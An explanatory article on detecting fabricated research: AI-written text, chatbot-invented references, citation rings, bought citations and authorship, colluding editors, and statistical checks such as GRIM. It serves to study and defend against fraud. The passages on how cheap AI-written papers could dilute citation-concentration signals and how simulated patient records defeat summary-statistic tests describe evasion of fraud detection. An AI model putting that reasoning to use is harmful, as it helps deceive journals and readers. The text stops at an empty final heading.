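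AI also makes independently written papers resemble each other. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of the same topic with nearly identical phrasing, probably because different people asked a chatbot for the same thing. Among ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic, any two shared on average 60–70% of their references. That seems high, but the paper gives no comparable figure for surveys from before ChatGPT, and surveys of a narrow topic have to cite many of the same papers. Wording is therefore becoming weaker evidence of whether two papers have a common source or were written independently.

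### AI-written text and fabricated content

If templates are fading, a journal might look for AI-written text instead. The most careful estimates of how common such text is are made across many papers, without judging individual ones. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, counted words in more than 14 million PubMed abstracts. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to project its frequency in 2024, then compared the projection with the actual figure. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 4.5 percentage points higher than projected, so at least 4.5% of abstracts had probably gone through a chatbot. Combining many such words raised the minimum to about 11%.

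The estimated minimum share of abstracts written with chatbot help was below 5% for Britain and Australia and above 15% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Kobak and colleagues note that native English speakers may use chatbots just as much but be better at removing the telltale words. A journal that treated these words as suspicious would mainly flag people who write in a second language.

Even a perfect detector of AI text would be poor at identifying fabricated papers. If 2% of papers were fabricated, and 80% of fabricators and half of honest authors used a chatbot, the detector would flag 16 fabricated papers and 490 honest ones out of every 1,000 papers. About 3% of the flagged papers would be fabricated, compared with 2% of all papers.

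Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, show that the detector can rank people who follow the rules as more suspicious than people who break them. Suppose a conference lets reviewers correct their English with AI but forbids them to share manuscripts with a chatbot. A reviewer who writes a full assessment and has a chatbot fix the grammar will look more suspicious than one who breaks the rules by pasting the confidential manuscript into a chatbot and then writes the review by hand. The same problem applies to fabrication, since a person can invent a dataset and describe it without AI.

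Text classifiers trained to detect misconduct have a similar limit. Bless and colleagues trained a separate model for each of several reasons for retraction. The best model's F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases found, was 0.93 on mill papers and 0.80 on falsified or fabricated data. The second score is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test papers were positive cases and flagging every paper would have scored 0.67. Mill papers have a house style, but a made-up measurement can be described in the same way as a real one.

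### Invented references

Chatbots also introduced a new trace, the invented reference. A language model that writes a reference without looking it up makes up a plausible one, often with real researchers' names and a real journal but a title that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts tests in which 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely invented.

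The best-known count of fabricated references in published papers is *Fabricated citations*, which Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free full-text archive. According to Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the team checked each reference that had a DOI or a PubMed number, and counted it as fabricated if the identifier led to a different work and they could not find the title in the major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references,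 says analysis* (2026).

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and got a much higher figure. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers. Some titles had always been impossible to find because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the team counted only missing titles above the rate before ChatGPT. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In PubMed Central, an estimated 0.27% of references were invented in August 2025.

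The *Lancet* audit implies a rate of about one in 9,000 for the same archive, even in early 2026, when the problem had grown. The audit probably missed most cases because many invented references have no identifier to check. Human reviewers put the accuracy of its system at 91%, but *Practical Neurology* notes that they measured how many flags were right, not how many invented references the system missed. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could be too high if anything else made titles harder to find after 2022.

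Conference papers in computing show the same rise:

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked over 17,000 papers from three conferences on language processing. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.
- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, checked four conferences on high-performance computing. They found none in the 2021 papers and 38 in the 2025 papers, spread over 13 of 353 papers.
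- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 in the 2025 proceedings of a conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

AI is the obvious cause because there were no cases before ChatGPT, though neither of the two big audits can prove it for any particular reference. The rise was steepest from mid-2024. Topaz told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that this reflects the 100 to 200 days a biomedical paper takes to get published. Publication delay can't fully explain the timing, because Zhao and colleagues saw the same pattern in preprints, which appear within days. They suspect AI search tools and research assistants that came into use around then.

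### What an invented reference says about a paper

Authors often don't know that their paper cites an invented reference. Topaz, who works on AI, became interested in the problem after asking a chatbot to polish a commentary. The chatbot added a reference that didn't exist, which an editor found even though Topaz had checked the references. Sakai and colleagues oppose penalties based on invented references alone, because authors can also pick up false entries from a reference manager or Google Scholar.

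The way invented references are spread across papers also looks more like carelessness than the work of paper mills. Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers had a few invented references among many real ones. Their authors tended to be inexperienced. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers, but by 2025 they had caught up in yearly output. This fits people using chatbots to write more than they could before, but it doesn't show whether their data are real.

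Some cases point to organised production. Topaz described 11 papers, published in one journal within a year, that covered several unrelated fields, listed the same two names among their authors, and contained 15 invented references in total. In another paper, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. That many invented references are hard to explain as a single mistake, and they give an editor good reason to ask for the data.

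Journals have let most of these references through. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained missing references and found that 85% of those references remained. Topaz's team found that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

### Checking references automatically

A program can check whether a cited work exists much more easily than whether an experiment took place. It extracts the reference list, looks up each title and identifier in databases such as Crossref, and reports whatever it can't match. In practice, extracting the list causes much of the trouble. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers did not lead to an existing work. The program had read the references from PDF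 files, in which lost spaces and broken lines had damaged genuine identifiers. İlter then checked the papers' source files and found that none of the 939 "phantoms" was invented. The corrected count was 13 invented references out of 9,012, or 0.14%, all of which the first version had missed.

Nine of the 13 references combined pieces of real publications. Two of those nine had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted, so checking only the identifier would not have caught them. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, which makes the 0.14% less certain than the total number of references suggests.

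Ready-made checkers also raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five on 104 references, 33 of which were faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If its error rates were the same on a journal's submissions and three references in 1,000 were invented, it would flag about 500 good references for every three invented ones. The test set was small and the references may have been unusually awkward, but an editor can't reject papers on the basis of these flags.

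Counting the failures in each paper helps a lot. Sakai and colleagues checked by hand every paper in which their program had found at least one doubtful reference:

| Doubtful references in the paper | Papers with an invented reference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 61% |

The mistakes of the program are mostly scattered, so several in one paper are unlikely unless something is wrong with its reference list.

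Publishers have begun to act on such checks. The organisers of ACL, one of the conferences Sakai and colleagues studied, found citations of non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers in 2026, according to Badalova and Mayr. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, deputy editor of *The Lancet*, says the journal screens references on submission and rejects papers with invented ones, but that current tools can't reliably recognise the most realistic fakes.

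Mills can run the same check before they submit. False alarms hardly matter to them, because they can simply replace a doubtful reference, whereas a journal must find out whether it is real, so even a bad checker is good enough for a mill. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, gave two ordinary chatbots 100 references and told them to look each one up. Ten of the references didn't exist, and one chatbot found all ten while the other found nine.

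Invented references may also disappear without any effort by mills. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, attributes almost all of them to general chatbots that write references without searching for them. Bienz and colleagues tried to get ChatGPT 5 to invent a complete reference and failed, although its references still contained wrong authors and invalid identifiers. They expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve. Their absence will then be weak evidence that a paper is real, since a fabricated paper can have a perfect reference list.

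Ali and Elawady distinguish invented works and garbled details from a third problem, in which a real and correctly cited paper doesn't support the claim. The letter about malaria control, which misrepresented earlier work by the researchers it criticized, was an example. Looking up the reference can't reveal this problem because the paper exists, so someone has to read it and compare it with the claim.

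## Citation rings, sold authorship and colluding editors

Even when a paper's text looks sound, an investigator can ask who cites it, who signed it and who accepted it. Honest researchers also cite their colleagues, write with friends and send manuscripts to editors they know, so dense connections prove little by themselves. The investigator needs a null model, which is a calculation of what the connections would look like if nobody were manipulating them. Each practice needs a different one:

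| Suspected practice | What investigators count | Null model |
|---|---|---|
| Citation ring | Citations between journals or authors | The number that their size and field predict |
| Sold authorship | Links among a researcher's co-authors | The links among the co-authors of similar researchers |
| Colluding editor | Accepted papers that the journal later retracted | The journal's overall retraction rate in the same years |

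### Finding rings among journals

A citation ring is a group of authors or journals that cite one another far more than their subjects explain. Journals have a motive to form one because the extra citations can raise their impact factor, which is the number of citations in one year to a journal's articles from the previous two years, divided by the number of those articles. Clarivate, which publishes the impact factor, withholds it from journals whose citations it considers distorted. It uses the term "citation stacking" when the distorting citations come from another journal.

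The best-known public method for finding such groups comes from Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*. They applied it to 48,821 journals:

1. For each year, they counted the citations from papers in journal A to papers that journal B had published in the previous two years.
2. A statistical model sorted the journals into blocks with similar citation habits, which roughly correspond to research fields.
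3. For each pair, they calculated an expected number of citations. This is the number of citations from A's block to B's block, multiplied by A's share of all the citations its block gives and by B's share of all the citations its block receives.
4. They marked the citations from A to B as excessive if there were too many to be due to chance, and if more than half of A's citations to B of any age went to the previous two years.
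5. They gave each journal a donor score, the share of its outgoing citations that are excessive and go to others in the set, and a recipient score, the same share of its incoming citations. They dropped every journal with both scores below 15%, recalculated, and repeated this until no more journals dropped out.
6. Linked journals that remained, with at least 50 citations among them, formed a group.

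Suppose the journals in one block give 10,000 citations to those in another. If journal A gives 2% of its block's citations and journal B receives 1% of its block's, the expected number of citations from A to B is 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2. Even ten would look odd, because under a Poisson distribution ten or more would occur in about one in 20,000 such pairs.

The method found 184 groups between 2010 and 2019, with an average of four journals each. They included 12 of the 22 groups that Clarivate had suspended for citation stacking, and the method detected ten of those 12 before Clarivate acted. Three standard programs for finding clusters in networks found none of the 22, because they look for densely connected groups and nearly every research field is densely connected.

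Some of the other groups had innocent causes. Two crystallography journals told authors who used a certain program to cite the paper describing it, and in one year articles in the two journals cited that paper, published in a third journal, 594 times. A single edition of the *Keats-Shelley Journal*'s annual bibliography of its field gave seven literature journals more than half of their impact factors. Other cases are harder to judge. Two surgery journals required case reports to cite a guideline in a third journal, and the guideline's author was an executive editor of the third journal and of one of the surgery journals.

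In 58% of the groups that Clarivate had not suspended, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations. Many apparent rings may therefore involve no agreement between journals.

### Large journals that feed small ones

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, later tested the method on 15 pairs of journals that Clarivate had named for stacking between 2018 and 2023, and it detected none of them. Some failures came from missing data, since several publishers don't share their reference lists publicly.

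The method missed two pairs with good data because the donor journal in each was large. Excessive citations from *Optik* made up 83% of the citations the *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* received, but less than 6% of the citations *Optik* gave. Step 5 dropped *Optik* for its low scores, which left the smaller journal without a partner and reduced its score to zero. Lowering the threshold for donors didn't help, because it kept so many large journals that the groups merged, in the extreme case into one of 3,056 journals.

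Mohasel Arjomandi then ignored the groups and flagged any journal that got at least 50 citations, and at least 15% of its total, from excessive sources. This caught 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate listed for stacking, after leaving out the two cases that inspired the change. It flagged 3.4% of journals overall. Large journals reach 50 excessive citations more easily, but listed journals were still five times as likely to be flagged as unlisted ones of the same size.

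The new rule is a weak basis for accusations. It flagged about 1,000 of 29,611 journals, and Clarivate had listed only 12 of those for stacking. Clarivate may have missed some, but there is no way to tell how many of the other flags are right. The rule had also flagged in advance only one of six journals that Clarivate newly listed for 2024 and 2025, which could be luck.

### A ring or a small specialty?

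People in a narrow specialty cite each other heavily because few others study the subject. Three kinds of evidence can help distinguish them from a citation ring.

The age of the cited papers is probably the most useful sign when checking journals. Someone trying to raise a journal's impact factor needs citations to its papers from the previous two years, whereas specialists also cite the classics of their field. In the *Optik* case, 99.5% of the citations went to papers from those two years. This sign is less useful for checking authors, whose citation counts include papers of any age.

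Another clue is whether citing and cited papers share a subject. Mohasel Arjomandi compared flagged pairs of journals with unflagged pairs that exchanged similar numbers of citations. The titles of citing and cited papers had less in common in the flagged pairs, whereas one would expect them to have more in common if the journals shared a specialty. Each citing paper in the flagged pairs also typically cited the other journal about twice instead of once.

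The third approach classifies citations by purpose, such as using a method or giving background. In *Trust-Aware Citation Cartel Ranking in Scholarly Knowledge Graphs*, Gupta, Udandarao and Bandi (2026) had a language model label citations this way, trained a smaller model on the labels, and applied it to about two million citations among computer science papers. They then ranked clusters of papers by the average of six measures, including how many citations stay inside the cluster and how many are superficial. The top cluster had 1,079 papers and 254 times as many internal citations as expected, and 64% of the citations were superficial.

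These figures are less suspicious than they look. Across all the labelled citations, 58% were superficial by the same definition, so the top cluster was only slightly above average. The expected number also isn't adjusted for field. If the team used the usual formula, 254 times the expected number means about two thirds of the cluster's citations were internal, which could easily be true of an honest specialty. The team didn't test the ranking against known rings, and presents it as a list of clusters to examine.

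### Citations for sale

People who buy citations don't need a ring, because they repay the citing authors with money instead of citations. In *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for buyers among more than 1.6 million profiles on Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts citations from almost any document it finds online. They picked five authors with highly irregular records and compared each with a similar researcher. Scopus lacked 96% of the citations that Google Scholar counted in the five authors' best year, compared with 43% for the comparison researchers. Ten papers each cited the same 45 works by one of the five. Of the 50 papers that cited the five most heavily, 18 referred to them only in the bibliography.

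The team then created a fictional scientist and had ChatGPT write, under that name, 20 papers on fake news that cited only each other. Three preprint servers accepted them, and Google Scholar credited the scientist with 380 citations, enough to rank 36th in the world for the topic. One server deleted the papers two weeks later, but the citations remained.

Finally, the team bought 50 citations for the fictional scientist from a company that advertised them. The citations came from five papers, four of which appeared one after another in a special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry. The five papers also cited several other people many times, so the company was probably serving several customers at once.

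Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite the author at least *n* times. Most scientists score 1, and the five suspicious authors scored between 23 and 45. Some Nobel laureates score above 40, because other papers often cite many of their works together. The team therefore multiplies the index by the share of the author's citations that come from those *n* papers. An index of 40 and a share of 10% give an adjusted score of 4. No laureate had an adjusted score above 2, while 485 scientists in a large database scored 5 or more. Four scientists known from public scandals all scored above 5, but four selected cases aren't enough to estimate how many citation buyers the adjusted index would miss.

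*How thousands of invisible citations sneak into papers* (Retraction Watch, 2023) reports on references that inflate citation counts but don't appear in the papers readers see. One author gained 1,564 citations this way. Comparing the counted references with those listed in the paper itself would expose the extra ones.

A suspicious citation record also doesn't show who arranged the citations. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes preprints that were reworded copies of real papers, with invented authors and many irrelevant references. The two researchers who gained most from them denied any involvement and said they had asked for the preprints to be removed. The researchers who found the network accept that someone could plant citations to discredit a colleague. *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, from the scholarly publishers' association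 ALPSP, adds that citation mills are harder to identify than invented references because their work can look like normal scholarship.

### Co-authors with no shared past or future

Real co-authors usually know each other. A student writes with a supervisor, then with the supervisor's colleagues, and many of them also write with one another. Simon Porter and Leslie McIntosh of the company Digital Science argue in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* that people who buy places on the same paper have no such history and are unlikely to publish together again.

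The clustering coefficient is the share of possible pairs among a researcher's co-authors who have written together. A researcher who writes 21 papers a year with the same four colleagues has a coefficient of 1. Someone who writes 21 papers with four new co-authors each time has 84 co-authors, who could form 3,486 pairs. Only 126 of those pairs have shared a paper, so the coefficient is about 0.04.

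A low coefficient can be innocent, since a statistician may help many unconnected teams. Porter and McIntosh therefore looked for researchers who also met these conditions:

- They had published for less than ten years and had more than 20 papers in one year.
- Fewer than ten researchers that year had a co-author network of the same size and coefficient.
- Their most frequent co-author had also started publishing fairly recently, so no supervisor explained the output.
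- They were linked through shared papers to the largest cluster of researchers who met the other conditions.

The last condition reflects how mills work, since their customers become coauthors at random on a limited number of papers. This links them in a network largely separate from ordinary science. In 2022, about 75% of the researchers who met the other conditions belonged to the largest cluster, compared with about 10% before 2018.

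The search found 2,056 researchers for 2020–2022. To test it, Porter and McIntosh took 3,739 papers from the Problematic Paper Screener, which mostly looks for tortured phrases and ignores co-authorship. About 10% had one of the 2,056 as an author, compared with 1.2% of randomly chosen papers. If 2% of all papers come from mills, and mill papers in general include such authors as often as these did, then about 16% of the papers with such an author would be from mills. Having one of these authors is therefore a reason to look more closely at a paper, but most such papers would be sound.

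Checking for coauthors of the 2,056 researchers is much less useful. Of the screener's papers, 37% had an author who had written with one of them, but so did 16% of the random papers.

Because the method flags only people with more than 20 papers a year, it misses a doctor who buys one paper for a promotion. It is better at finding bulk buyers and the few names that a mill reuses to make its author lists look experienced. Finding single buyers takes other evidence, such as mills' advertisements. *How to fight fake papers* describes how Anna Abalkina matched a Russian mill's advertisements to published papers and found 451 that it may have sold.

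This method mostly misses gift authorship. *Beyond genuine collaboration* (Marcelino, 2026) cites a review of health-science surveys that put honorary authorship at 18% when respondents judged it themselves and 51% when the surveys applied medical journals' criteria. An honorary author is often the boss, who has worked with everyone else on the list. Colleagues who regularly add each other to their papers would have a very high clustering coefficient, just like a close research team.

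### Author details, and the argument over foreign co-authors

Sabel and colleagues look at details of a single paper that an editor can check in a minute. Their points system has a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, and about a third of the papers it flags are fake. A simpler rule, which flags papers with both a private email address and a hospital affiliation, caught 85% of known fakes. If 5.8% of papers are fake, as they estimate, then 84% of the papers this rule flags are fake at the 1% false-alarm rate measured on papers from 2000, and 40% at the 8% rate measured on papers from 2010. The false-alarm rate on today's papers is unknown, and about 15% of corresponding authors in PubMed use a private address.

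A mill gave Sabel a list of 98 papers it had produced, and the team's indicators flagged 96 of them. This is good evidence that the indicators can detect that mill's papers, but the test didn't measure how often they flag genuine ones.

Sabel and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for their first rule, which flags papers with a private email address and no international co-author. Other studies suggest that international co-authors can be a warning sign. Of the screener's papers that Porter and McIntosh could link to their network, 50% had international co-authors, compared with 8% of those they couldn't link. The CDC WONDER papers, with their many new links between the United States and Pakistan, also fit this idea.

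The disagreement probably arises because mills sell authorship in two ways. Some sell a whole paper to one team, so the authors are colleagues from one country, often one hospital. Others advertise each author place separately on Telegram and sell to buyers in any country. The screener's papers fit this explanation, since 56% of the unlinked ones came from a single institution, compared with 27% of the linked ones. The share that could be linked also varied by country, from 25% of papers with Chinese authors to 94% of those with Saudi authors. However, the search was designed to find people with many unrelated co-authors, so it was bound to find more international papers.

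Whether a paper has foreign co-authors is therefore not much use as a general warning sign. It makes more sense to check whether the particular authors have a plausible connection, such as a shared project, an earlier paper or a former supervisor.

### Editors who accept too many bad papers

The journal *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could check whether some editors had accepted far more bad papers than others. The journal had published 276,956 articles, accepted by 18,329 editors, and 702 of the articles had been retracted.

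The null model assumes that all editors are equally good at their job, so each article has the same chance of retraction as any other article from its year, whoever accepted it. Under this model, an editor's number of retractions follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which describes the total of many independent yes-or-no events with different probabilities. The model uses yearly rates because the retraction rate changed over time, and an editor shouldn't look worse for having worked in a year with a high rate.

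Suppose an editor accepted 100 articles in a year when 0.1% of articles were later retracted and 100 in a year when 0.5% were. The expected number of retractions is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. The chance of four or more is about 0.3% for one editor, but if all 18,329 editors had the same record of acceptances, about 60 would reach four by luck.

Richardson and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which here limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5% of the editors flagged. It works like the correction that Suchak and colleagues applied to the depression papers, but without the extra divisor of 3.93, so the limit for rank *k* is 0.05 × *k* / 18,329. The test flagged 22 editors, so each had a p-value of at most about 0.00006. The editor in the example would need six retractions to be flagged.

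The same test on articles that had drawn comments on PubPeer flagged 33 editors. The team also found authors whose articles went to flagged editors unusually often. Altogether, the team flagged 45 people who had worked as editors. They made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of all articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. The journal had retracted about 6% of the articles they accepted and about 0.2% of the articles other editors accepted.

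The 30.2% overstates how well the test predicts misconduct, because the team chose many of these people for having a lot of retractions. Facts that the team did not use for most of the flags are more convincing. More than half of the 45 had also written articles that *PLOS ONE* retracted. One group, whose members worked in four countries and served between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own manuscripts to each other. The journal has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted, citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review.

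An editor could also be flagged for being fooled repeatedly, or for working in a field that paper mills target. The team could check the effect of field only in cell biology, where the result held. Fast acceptance was a poor sign at *PLOS ONE*. The test flagged 88 editors for often accepting articles within 30 days, but few authors repeatedly had their articles handled by those editors, and the journal had once encouraged quick decisions.

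The test flagged 53 editors at ten Hindawi journals for retractions, and at least seven series of IEEE conferences had unusually many papers with tortured phrases every year they were held. Reviewers can collude too. *How to fight fake papers* mentions six suspect papers in a psychology journal whose supposedly independent reviewers always submitted their reports at the same time.

### What retractions leave out

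The test counts only the bad papers that somebody has already found, so an editor who accepts fabrications that nobody notices looks normal. It also needs a long record. At *PLOS ONE*'s average retraction rate, an editor who had accepted ten articles would be flagged only after three retractions.

Retractions aren't independent of each other either. Journals now publish most retraction notices in batches of more than ten. If a journal suspects an editor and retracts many of that editor's articles at once, the test will flag the editor but add nothing to what the journal already knew. The nearly identical notices for the group of editors suggest that this happened at *PLOS ONE*. PubPeer comments reduce the problem because they come from readers and often appear before a retraction, but readers also tend to search where they have already found something.

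### Shared images, moving journals and growth

The network of 2,213 articles with shared images gives evidence about how the articles were produced as well as how they were accepted, because its subgroups were so concentrated in a few years and publishers. Richardson and colleagues measured the concentration with Shannon entropy, which is zero if all of a subgroup's articles come from one year and highest if they are spread evenly over all years. They think mills place such batches with the help of people inside the journals. A mill that finds a careless journal and sends it everything would leave the same pattern, so the images alone don't prove collusion.

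Mills also need new journals when databases drop the old ones. Archived copies of the website of the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a business that guarantees publication, list 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024, with 188 different journals over the whole period. Of the journals ARDA listed in 2020, Scopus covered 39 and later dropped 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of all journals in Scopus. In May 2021, ARDA removed from its website a group of journals that Scopus had dropped, and added new ones. Richardson and colleagues call this "journal hopping". The practice limits the value of any blacklist. Scopus and its competitor Web of Science also each drop only about a hundred journals a year, a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

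Suspected mill papers have doubled in number every 1.5 years (about 59% growth a year), retracted papers every 3.3 years and all papers every 15 years (about 5% a year). If these rates held for ten years, there would be about 100 times as many suspected mill papers but only 1.6 times as many papers overall.

Fabrication may actually be growing more slowly. The figure comes from 32,786 papers on lists that investigators compiled, and these lists also grow when more people search or when software makes searching easier. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may have gone undetected for a long time.

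### What AI changes

The papers that supply the citations used to be the expensive part of a citation ring. A chatbot can now write them for almost nothing, so a seller can spread the citations over many more papers. Suppose 20 customers want 500 citations each. A seller with 25 papers must cite each customer 20 times in every paper, which gives each customer a concentration index of 20. With 500 papers, one citation per customer in each paper is enough, and the index falls to 1, like that of most scientists. An investigator could still notice the same 20 names in every bibliography. With 5,000 papers, each paper needs to cite only two customers, and the seller can rotate the pairs so that any two customers appear together in only about 26 papers.

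A chatbot can also match each paper's subject to the customer's work and mention every reference in the text. This removes the mismatched titles and unused bibliography entries that exposed earlier sellers, and makes a citation ring look more like a group of researchers who share a specialty.

A citation seller still has to get the citing papers counted. Google Scholar counted preprints by a scientist who didn't exist, so this takes almost no effort there. Scopus mostly counts papers from selected journals, so a seller would generally need 5,000 acceptances to get 5,000 papers counted. Evaluators can therefore make citations harder to buy by using a more selective database, although journals with colluding editors get into those too.

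AI does less to hide sold authorship. The customers are real people who need papers under their own names, and a chatbot can't give them a history of working together. A mill could sell the same five people a series of papers so that they look like a stable research team, but many customers need only one paper.

Journal editors are still people, though they may not be who they claim to be. The impostors at Hindawi fabricated their credentials before chatbots were widely used, and inventing a convincing scholar is easier now. AI also weakens the test for colluding editors. If fabricated papers become harder to recognise, journals will retract fewer of them and readers will post fewer comments on them, so a corrupt editor's record will look more like everyone else's. Counting how often a few editors handle each other's manuscripts would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on knowing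 which papers are fake.

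## Invented numbers and generated images

The flags covered so far rely on an unusual rate, a repeated template or an odd network, so most of them need many papers. Other checks need only one paper, because they test whether its numbers and images could have come from the work it describes. Because these checks don't depend on how much an author publishes, faster honest research doesn't weaken them, but better ways of inventing data do.

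### Means that cannot exist

The simplest check is GRIM, short for granularity-related inconsistency of means. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) illustrates it with a spoof study in which 28 people rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it is that pigs can fly. The study reports a mean of 5.19, which is impossible. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be one too, and no whole number divided by 28 rounds to 5.19. A total of 145 gives 5.179, which rounds to 5.18, and 146 gives 5.214, which rounds to 5.21.

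The test takes three steps:

1. Multiply the mean by the number of people and round to a whole number: 5.19 × 28 = 145.32, so 145.
2. Divide that total by the number of people and round as the paper does: 5.18.
3. If the result differs from the reported mean, the mean is impossible.

If 28 people give whole-number scores, their mean can have only 28 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings, so a randomly chosen mean has a 72% chance of failing the GRIM test. The test weakens as groups grow, and with 100 or more people almost any two-decimal mean passes. GRIMMER extends the test to standard deviations. Statcheck recalculates p-values from a paper's reported test statistics.

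Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71. Of these, 36 had at least one impossible mean and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in all nine cases. Two articles needed extensive corrections. It is very unlikely that half of the tested articles were fabricated, so an impossible mean is strong evidence of a mistake but weak evidence of fraud. An impossible mean is more suspicious if the reported test statistic follows exactly from it. Real test statistics are calculated from the raw data, whereas someone without data might type made-up means into an online calculator.

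Honest data can fail GRIM if the person running it misunderstands the measurement. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic flagged several means as impossible, but the researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings. The right multiplier was therefore two or three times the number of participants, which made some of those means possible. Ages can fail because researchers recorded them in decimals. Omitting a final zero also matters, because with 16 people a mean of 3.4 is possible but 3.40 is not.

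Even the rounding rule can decide whether a mean passes. A trial with 40 cancer patients per group reported a mean of 5.67 on a whole-number scale. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which the usual rule rounds up to 5.68, so the 2026 commentary counts 5.67 as a failure. Brown and Heathers allow rounding in either direction and would have passed it. The journal later retracted the trial's article after concerns about its data and p-values.

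### Baseline tables and last digits

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, and its first table usually compares the groups before treatment. If the assignment was random, the p-value for each comparison is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Many p-values near 0 mean that the groups are too different, and many near 1 mean that they are too similar, as they might be if someone invented one column and adjusted it slightly to make the other.

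The best-known version of this test is the Carlisle method. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, describe an analysis of 5,087 trials in which a strict threshold flagged about 1.6% of the unretracted trials. Grouping the trials by author singled out Boldt, Fujii and Reuben, who all have several retracted trials.

A looser threshold produces many false alarms. In *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, Levayer and colleagues checked 167 trials in spine journals and questioned any whose combined p-value was below 0.05 or above 0.95. About 17 of 167 honest trials should fall outside those limits by chance. They found no widespread evidence of fabrication.

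Combining p-values can also make an honest trial look suspicious. The Stouffer method, which Levayer and colleagues used, converts each p-value to a standard score *z*, adds the scores, and divides by the square root of their number. Ten comparisons with p = 0.9 each have *z* = 1.28, so the combined score is 10 × 1.28 / √10 = 4.05. If the ten measurements were independent, an honest trial would score that high about once in 40,000 times. But if they all reflect the same thing, as weight, waist and body mass index largely do, the method counts one coincidence ten times, and the correct combined value is still about 0.9. Researchers also often balance the groups deliberately, for example by sex, which makes them more alike than chance would.

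Another test uses last digits. If a scale shows weights to a tenth of a kilogram, each final digit should appear about 10% of the time, but people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. This test wrongly flags honest data when the measurement is coarse. The Barthel Index, which scores how well patients manage daily tasks, moves in steps of five, so every score ends in 0 or 5. In a chi-squared test, a value of 17 is enough to fail, and 100 honest Barthel scores would give at least 400.

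### Simulating the patients

These tests catch people who invent summary statistics directly. Someone who types 5.19 because it looks right, without collecting the 28 answers it supposedly summarizes, may violate constraints that few people think about.

A program can generate individual records first and then calculate the statistics. If it draws 28 whole-number answers and calculates the mean, standard deviation and p-value from them, all three will be possible. If it assigns imaginary patients to groups at random, the baseline table will look random. If it draws weights from a bell curve and rounds them, their last digits will be evenly spread. Mo and colleagues likewise conclude that GRIM and Statcheck can't detect plausible invented records with correctly calculated statistics. Fraudsters who could program have always been able to do this, and chatbots now let people who can't program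 do it too.

Relationships between variables are harder to simulate. A program that draws every column separately produces patients whose age is unrelated to their health. *Tools of the data detective* describes a test that collects a correlation, such as the one between depression and anxiety, from many published studies and checks whether the suspect study's value fits. An honest study can fail this test if its participants are unusual. For example, if all of them are severely depressed, their depression scores vary little, which weakens the correlation with anxiety.

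### Invented trials since 2023

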